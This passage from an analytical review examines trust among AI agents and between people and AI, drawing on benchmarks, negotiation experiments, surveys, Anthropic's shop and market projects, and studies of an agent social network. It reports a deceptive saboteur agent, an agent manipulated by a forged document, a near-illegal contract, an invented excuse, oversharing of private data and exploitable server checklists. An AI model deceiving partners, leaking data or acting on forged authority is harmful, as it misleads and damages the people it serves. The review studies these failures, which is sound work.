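1. The success raises the probability that the partner was good at X from 70% to 87.5%.
2. With a probability of 40%, the software change replaces the partner's ability with a fresh draw that is equally likely to be good or weak. The probability that the partner is good is now 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%.
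3. The partner will therefore succeed at the last job with a probability of 0.725 × 90% + 0.275 × 30% = 73.5%.
4. A failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 0.265 × 12 = 3.18. The backup costs 3.50, so the agent should delegate.

If the partner fails the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88, and the agent should buy the backup. Ability at Y is independent of ability at X, so the result of the second job is irrelevant in either case, and an agent that became suspicious after a failure at Y would be making a mistake.

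The instructions do not specify whether the partner is a person or an AI. The correct answer is the same either way, as with the checking formula, so the same standard of calibrated trust applies to human trust in AI and to trust between AI agents.

Seven models differed widely in how well they met it:

| Model | All three decisions correct | Needless tests (of 32) | Short-sighted first choices (of 15) |
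|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 |

Qwen's score partly reflects the format of its answers. A scenario ended as soon as a model gave an answer that the scoring program couldn't read, and Qwen missed 98 decisions this way. Haiku missed none, so its low score comes from its choices.

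The needless tests occurred in 32 scenarios where an agent worked with two partners and might later have to replace one of them. The agent could pay to test either partner first, but the tests cost more than they were worth. The seven models still bought 108 tests, 107 of them on the partner who was certain to stay. This mistake is understandable, since information about that partner would remain useful for longer, but 61 of the tests could not have reduced later costs at all.

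Some models made the opposite mistake when they could learn about a partner through ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent chooses between two advisers' shipping routes or reserves both. Reserving both is slightly cheaper at first (1.84 against 1.86), but the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked. If it uses one adviser's route, it learns whether that adviser was right, and this information lowers the total expected cost from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 scenarios with this kind of choice, Sonnet took the short-sighted option 14 times and Haiku took it every time.

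Sonnet 5's results also show why a count of checks can be misleading. In seven pairs of matched scenarios, it always paid for an audit when the audit was the best choice. But it also bought information it didn't need, and it never chose the work arrangement that would have taught it about its partner, though it needed that information. In a game like Chen's, the same model might look wary and seem to value information about its teammates.

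Better information about the partner didn't reliably fix these mistakes. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner. In decisions that followed identical histories, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. A model can therefore have an accurate estimate of a partner's reliability and still decide poorly whether to rely on that partner.

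Chu and Huang tested only models, on a single run of each scenario. Their results don't show whether people would do better, although a person could take the same test.

### Remembering who obstructed a deal

Trust can also affect whose proposals an agent supports. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate 20 times in a row. The agents represented parties such as a drone company and a city transport department. Each negotiation covered five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent tried to make every negotiation fail while pretending to bargain in good faith. There was always a deal that suited the other four, and they could pass it without the saboteur's vote.

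Each of the five agents kept a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other four. Agent A's score for B could differ from B's score for A. The agents did not see transcripts of earlier negotiations when they bargained, so the scores were their only information about the past.

Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating the scores. A model could choose its own criteria, follow a fixed set of five, or supply evidence for the beta reputation rule, an older method from research on software agents. For the beta rule, the model reads the transcript after each negotiation and counts positive and negative observations about each party. For example, accepting an offer that meets the party's own stated conditions counts as positive and breaking a commitment counts as negative, while simply rejecting an offer counts as neither.

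A program then turns the counts into a score. It divides the positive and negative counts by their total, so each negotiation with any evidence adds exactly one unit. It also multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.9, so that old behaviour gradually matters less. If *r* is the accumulated positive evidence and *s* the negative, then

trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Suppose that an agent makes three positive observations and one negative observation about a new partner, then sees two negative ones in the next negotiation and nothing relevant in the one after that:

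| After negotiation | Positive evidence *r* | Negative evidence *s* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1: three positive, one negative | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2: two negative | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.9 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.225 | 0.43 |
| 3: no evidence | 0.608 | 1.103 | 0.43 |

A newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, whereas Taddeo's agents would give it no trust. Because old evidence fades, even a partner with a perfect record can never reach 0.92. Because of the division, keeping one promise in a negotiation raises the score as much as keeping ten.

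Honest agents usually identified the saboteur. Sarker and colleagues counted a success when an agent gave the saboteur a lower score than anyone else. Random scores would produce this result about a quarter of the time. By the fifth negotiation, the success rate in the main setting was between 82.5% and 100%, depending on the model and method. Over the whole series, the beta rule succeeded 89.5% to 95.4% of the time. The other methods were less consistent. When the models chose their own criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded about 98% of the time, but Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded only 75% to 89% of the time.

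These figures concern rankings rather than outright distrust. Under the beta rule, the saboteur's score mostly stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a stranger's, while honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents had noticed that the saboteur was less cooperative than the others but recorded little evidence against it.

### From trust scores to better deals

Identifying the saboteur didn't automatically lead to more agreements. The next table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal when one of the four honest parties was a hard bargainer. All results with real scores use the beta rule. In the third row, Grok's agents received the scores Grok had formed without instructions, along with instructions on how to use them.

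| What the agents received | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Scores without instructions | 35.5% | 45.0% |
| The same scores, with instructions added | 66.0% | Not tested |
| Scores and instructions throughout | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| Random scores and instructions | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, and instructions | 49.0% | 31.0% |

Grok's agreement rate rose by 23 points when the agents had both scores and instructions. Scores alone didn't significantly raise agreement for either model. Adding instructions to the same scores raised Grok's agreement by 30.5 points (third row), which shows that Grok already had useful information but wasn't acting on it.

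The 23-point gain is the largest in the study and comes from one model in one setting. Random scores with the same instructions raised Grok's agreement rate by 10 points. That increase is not statistically significant, but it suggests that some of the 23-point gain could come from the instructions. The instructions made almost no difference for Gemini with the beta rule. Gemini's best result, 52.5%, came from its own criteria with instructions.

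Most failed negotiations came close to a deal. A hard bargainer would reject an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one, the saboteur would reject it too, and two rejections were enough to block the deal. The hard bargainer usually gave the saboteur its lowest trust score, but in its private reasoning it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that the saboteur's rejection had made its own vote decisive. When given instructions, Grok's hard bargainers accepted good offers from honest parties more often.

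A purchasing agent could fail in the same way. It might correctly rate one supplier as unreliable but still turn down a fair offer from a reliable one because it expects the unreliable supplier to offer something better. Its owner would not find this mistake by checking the trust scores, since the scores would be correct.

### More cooperation and more oversharing

Trust can also lead an agent to reveal more than it should. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, paired an agent that needed information with one that held sensitive data. In one example, a project manager's agent needs a team's total cost for a budget. The other agent could answer with a single sum, but might also send everyone's names and salaries.

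The researchers set the second agent's trust in the first to low, medium or high. With higher trust, the agents generally completed more tasks but also disclosed more information than the tasks required. This pattern appeared in several models, though its strength varied. Splitting the sensitive data among several agents, or adding an agent to supervise disclosures, reduced oversharing at high trust.

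However, Xu and colleagues set the trust level themselves instead of letting the agents form their own trust, and that level also determined how strictly an agent guarded its data and how much detail it gave. Part of the result is therefore built in, because an agent with looser disclosure rules will disclose more. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when a developer tells agents to trust each other than about trust that grows from experience.

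The same trade-off can arise when people trust an AI. The woman with the rash may get better advice if she tells the chatbot her full medical history, but the company that runs it may then have more information about her than her question required. She can hesitate before typing something private, but a purchasing agent might reveal its owner's highest acceptable price in a friendly exchange with a selling agent before anyone at the manufacturer notices.

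### Which designs measure trust between two parties

The three 2026 experiments are all presented as studies of trust between agents or reliance on partners, but they differ in how much the partner can respond.

| Experiment | Can the partner respond? | Directions of trust measured | Could people take the trustor's role unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | D can't; the three copies of the model can | One, towards D or the team as a whole | They could play the game, but without a memoryless baseline |
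| Chu and Huang | Only as the scenario's rules specify | One | Yes |
| Sarker and colleagues | Yes | Both, for every pair | They could negotiate and give scores, but would remember more than the scores |

Only Sarker and colleagues measure trust within real pairs, in both directions. All five agents usually ran on the same model, but they had different roles and histories, so it makes sense to treat them as separate parties. The design produces the round-robin scores that the social relations model needs. Researchers could use these scores to test whether an honest agent that especially trusts another honest agent is especially trusted in return. The main analysis is narrower and tests whether honest agents recognise the saboteur and benefit from doing so.

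People could take part in such negotiations, and instructors have long used games of this type to teach negotiation. But people's memories would make the trust scores hard to manipulate. An experimenter can replace a language model's trust scores with random numbers, and the model has nothing to compare them with. A person who had spent an hour arguing with the saboteur would notice that a score of 0.9 for that partner was wrong.

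Chu and Huang's scenarios would be the easiest to use to compare people and language models directly. Researchers could give both the same scenarios and describe the partner as a person in half of them and as an AI in the other half. The correct decisions would be the same for both descriptions, so a trustor whose choices consistently changed with the description would be biased towards one kind of partner.

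## Evidence from systems in use

In the experiments so far, a researcher decided what the trustor could see and recorded what it did. Records of AI in everyday use seldom contain this information. Large surveys measure how many people use AI and how many say they trust it. The evidence on AI agents is much thinner and consists mainly of a small number of field reports, including two from the offices of one AI company and several about one social network.

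### People who use AI without trusting it

The Quinnipiac University Poll asks Americans how often they think they can trust information generated by AI. Its March 2026 release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, described trust as low and use as increasing. 21% answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", and 76% chose "only some of the time" or "hardly ever". The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that these figures had barely changed since April 2025, although its headline suggests a decline in trust. Since the previous poll, the share of people who use AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI had fallen from 33% to 27%.

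Among American adults, 73% have used AI and 21% say they can trust its information most of the time. Even if all of that 21% have used AI, at least 52% of adults have used it without saying they can trust its information most of the time.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, in which more than half were unwilling to trust AI. *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption* (Knowles, 2025) reports that 66% of respondents used AI regularly, so at least 16% used it regularly despite being unwilling to trust it.

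People can rely on a system they say they distrust. Someone who trusts AI "only some of the time" may choose to use it only for the tasks it does well. Checking can also take very little effort. A person who asks a chatbot to draft an email will probably read it before sending it, and one who asks for a source can open the source.

Whether people use AI also depends on their alternatives. A woman with a rash may think that her chatbot is wrong a third of the time and still consult it at midnight, because her own guess would be worse. Some people probably also trust AI more than they admit, since participants in experiments on AI advice accepted a lot of wrong answers.

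The wording of the question also affects the answers. YouGov (2026) asked Americans in February how much they trust AI, rather than how often they can trust its information, and 35% said they trusted it at least a fair amount.

These surveys cannot show which explanation is right, because they measure use rather than reliance. In the Quinnipiac poll, 20% said they use AI for medical advice. The woman who cancelled her appointment would give the same answer as someone who read the chatbot's advice and went to the doctor anyway. Researchers would learn more by asking people about the last time they used AI for advice, whether they checked the advice, and what they then did.

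### An AI manager and an AI shopkeeper

Research on systems with several agents often still treats the human user as the one who trusts. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reviews 180 studies related to such systems and defines trust as a user's willingness to rely on an AI system. Reports on how agents treat each other in practice are harder to find.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one of the longer working relationships between two agents. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in its office. In the second phase, the company gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that used the same underlying model. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it.

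Cash denied over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. This 89% approval rate might mean that Cash was a trusting manager, or equally that both agents tended to be generous. The second explanation is plausible because Anthropic suspects that many of the models' mistakes came from their training to be helpful. Cash's approvals would be better evidence of trust if it had become stricter after Claudius made a costly mistake, or had refused similar requests from another agent, but Anthropic reports neither comparison.

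Cash was not a very useful check on Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents were ready to agree to an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law, until an employee stepped in. Anthropic attributes their common blind spots to the model they share, which fits the experiments in which models often missed their own errors.

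Anthropic prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making a customer an offer. This helped more than the manager did, and Claudius's quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits. The checking is not evidence that Claudius had come to distrust its suppliers, since Anthropic had told it to check.

The two agents sometimes chatted all night and congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence". Their messages sound like those of close colleagues, but neither agent risked anything by sending them, so the messages are better evidence that two copies of a model can reinforce each other's tone than that the agents trusted each other.

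Anthropic also lent the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who, according to a first-person account in To Vima, staged a boardroom coup against Cash. Claudius passed on a document in which the board had supposedly suspended Cash's power to approve decisions. Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the shop became free. This is the closest the project came to showing trust between agents, because Cash acted on information from Claudius at a real cost to the business. But Cash may have believed the official-looking document rather than Claudius. Sending Cash the same document from a stranger would have helped separate the two explanations.

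### A market where agents make the deals

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade on behalf of 69 employees for a week (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained in ordinary language and could not consult them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

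These agents relied on each other's word. One buyer's agent agreed to pay $65 for a folding bike that it knew only from the seller's description. But the agents could not inspect the goods or ask their owners to, so they could only choose whether to make a deal. The owners were also colleagues who would meet in person, which made fraud unlikely. Anthropic doesn't report how an agent treated a partner that had misled it.

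While arranging a free day out with an employee's dog, one agent claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a human on the internet. The other agent still agreed to the outing. It may have believed the story, or the story may not have affected its decision.

Anthropic's market experiment is stronger evidence about people's trust in AI than about trust between agents. Employees let agents commit them to real exchanges, though each had received $100 to spend. Anthropic also ran three versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, it randomly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20.

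The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Their satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to how well their agents had done. But they were volunteers at an AI company, and other people might be more suspicious.

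### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-like discussion site meant for AI agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first 40 days. If trust between agents grew out of ordinary contact, a record this large should contain signs of it, such as agents returning to partners that had helped them.

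The agents had little lasting contact. Only 3.3% of the links from one agent to another were reciprocated, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The 22% is for Twitter and concerns who follows whom, so that comparison is not exact. In 91.4% of discussions, the agent that started the thread never commented in it.

This doesn't mean the agents distrusted each other. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents had no persistent memory between sessions, so they could hardly build up a view of a partner. They also followed a checklist, which they downloaded from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes. Until about 1 March, the checklist did not include looking for replies to their own posts.

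When a new checklist told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, the number of daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out explicit steps and ignore general advice. But the same checklist told agents to make replying to activity on their own posts their top priority, and the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The study had only four days of data after the change and no group of agents that kept the old instructions.

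Moltbook's reputation system was no help in deciding whom to trust. The agent with the highest score, about 235,000 points, had written only four posts. The ten accounts that had posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found more social behaviour in *MoltNet*, which followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced the norms of their communities. The two studies are compatible, because an agent can adapt to what wins approval without forming a relationship with anyone. For the same reason, the agents' response to an audience does not show that they trusted particular partners.

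It is also unclear how many participants were acting as AI agents. Moltbook has a test to keep people from posting directly, but they can get around it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites an estimate that humans may influence most active accounts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says that researchers can't distinguish human prompting from the agents' own behaviour using public records alone. An exchange between two accounts could therefore belong to any of the four pairings of people and AI systems.

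On Moltbook, agents relied more clearly on whoever controlled the server than on each other. Each agent downloaded and followed a new checklist from the server every half hour because its owner had installed Moltbook's software. *When Agents Talk* warns that a few malicious people could exploit such built-in trust to influence many agents at once.

### Reliance chosen by the designer

Most multi-agent software in use gives its agents little choice about which agents to rely on. In ChatDev, a coding agent receives the design agent's plan because the developers arranged the stages in that order. Pranav V and colleagues note that ChatDev and a similar system, MetaGPT, do only limited checks on the content of such intermediate work. If the coding agent has no instruction or tool for checking the plan, its acceptance of the plan shows how much the developers trusted the design stage.

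Pranav V and colleagues classify reliance by how much control a person keeps and by what happens to the work. Trust is "assistive" if the person reviews the work before it takes effect and "delegated" if the agent acts with little supervision. "Process" trust concerns repeated rounds of writing and revision, and "propagated" trust concerns work that others reuse later.

They give the example of a patch, a small correction to a program. At one company, a developer reads the patch before accepting it. At another, an agent adds the same patch to the program without review. The patch is equally reliable at both companies, but at the second a subtle mistake may go unnoticed until the program fails. An observer who saw only that both companies had used the patch would not know that only one had reviewed it.

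Permissions can also determine reliance between companies. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a system in which a manufacturer's purchasing agent may place orders only up to a certain value, within a set time, and with partners whose trust score is above a minimum. If the manufacturer sets that minimum at 80 and the agent turns down a supplier with a score of 75, the refusal is the manufacturer's decision. If the agent then chooses between two suppliers with scores of 85 and 95, the choice may reveal something about the agent, provided that no other rule decides it.

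Pranav V and colleagues suggest attaching a record to each piece of work that one agent passes to another. The record would state who produced the work, what evidence supports it and what remains unchecked, for example that nobody had confirmed the version of a software component. A coding agent that receives a plan would then have a reason to check some parts more carefully than others. But the agent that produced the plan also writes the record, so the coding agent would still have to decide whether to believe it. The record also doesn't include what the coding agent does next, which researchers would need to know to study its trust.

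### What a log would have to contain

A company could measure how much its agent trusts its partners if it logged the right data. The table uses the purchasing agent as an example.

| Log entry | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent could check | It could look up the supplier's stock | Accepting a promise may have been its only option |
| What the check cost | $20 per lookup | Skipping the check may have been thrift |
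| The partner history the agent could see | 46 of the last 50 deliveries were on time | A habit may look like trust in this supplier |
| The rules in force | Check every order above $5,000 | The company's decision may look like the agent's |
| The decision and the outcome | Accepted without a check; arrived late | Nobody can tell whether the trust was justified |

Suppose a late delivery costs $1,000 and a lookup catches 90% of false promises. The supplier in the table is late 8% of the time, so a lookup prevents an average loss of 0.9 × 0.08 × $1,000 = $72 and is well worth its $20 cost. For a supplier that is late only 1% of the time, a lookup prevents an average loss of $9 and isn't worthwhile. An agent with calibrated trust would check the first supplier but not the second. An agent that checked neither would be trusting the first too much or ignoring the histories.

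*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) proposes a similar record for trade between agents. The record includes the offer, how much of it the buyer could verify, the decision, the outcome and the buyer's next choice of partner. The next choice is useful because an agent that returns to a supplier after a late delivery shows some tolerance. However, that choice is hard to interpret without the cost of checking and the history that the agent could see, which the record leaves out.

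Even a complete log would not show what caused the agent's behaviour. The manufacturer may place its largest orders with its oldest suppliers, so the agent's checks could depend on the size of the order rather than the supplier's record. To separate these effects, the manufacturer could hide the supplier's history from the agent in a random sample of small orders. This would resemble the memoryless baseline in Chen's escape game, but with real orders and a partner that can respond. There would still be no outcome to record when the agent rejected a supplier's promise and bought elsewhere.

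A chatbot company could keep a similar log of its users, but with larger gaps. If the woman with the rash shows the rash to a friend who is a nurse, the company won't know that she checked the chatbot's answer. An agent can check an answer only with the tools and contacts it has, so its owner can record every attempt.

A researcher would need logs from both companies to find out whether trust between their agents is mutual. For example, a manufacturer's log might show that its purchasing agent had stopped checking a supplier's promises, but only the supplier's log could show whether its selling agent had begun to reserve stock for the manufacturer before orders were confirmed.
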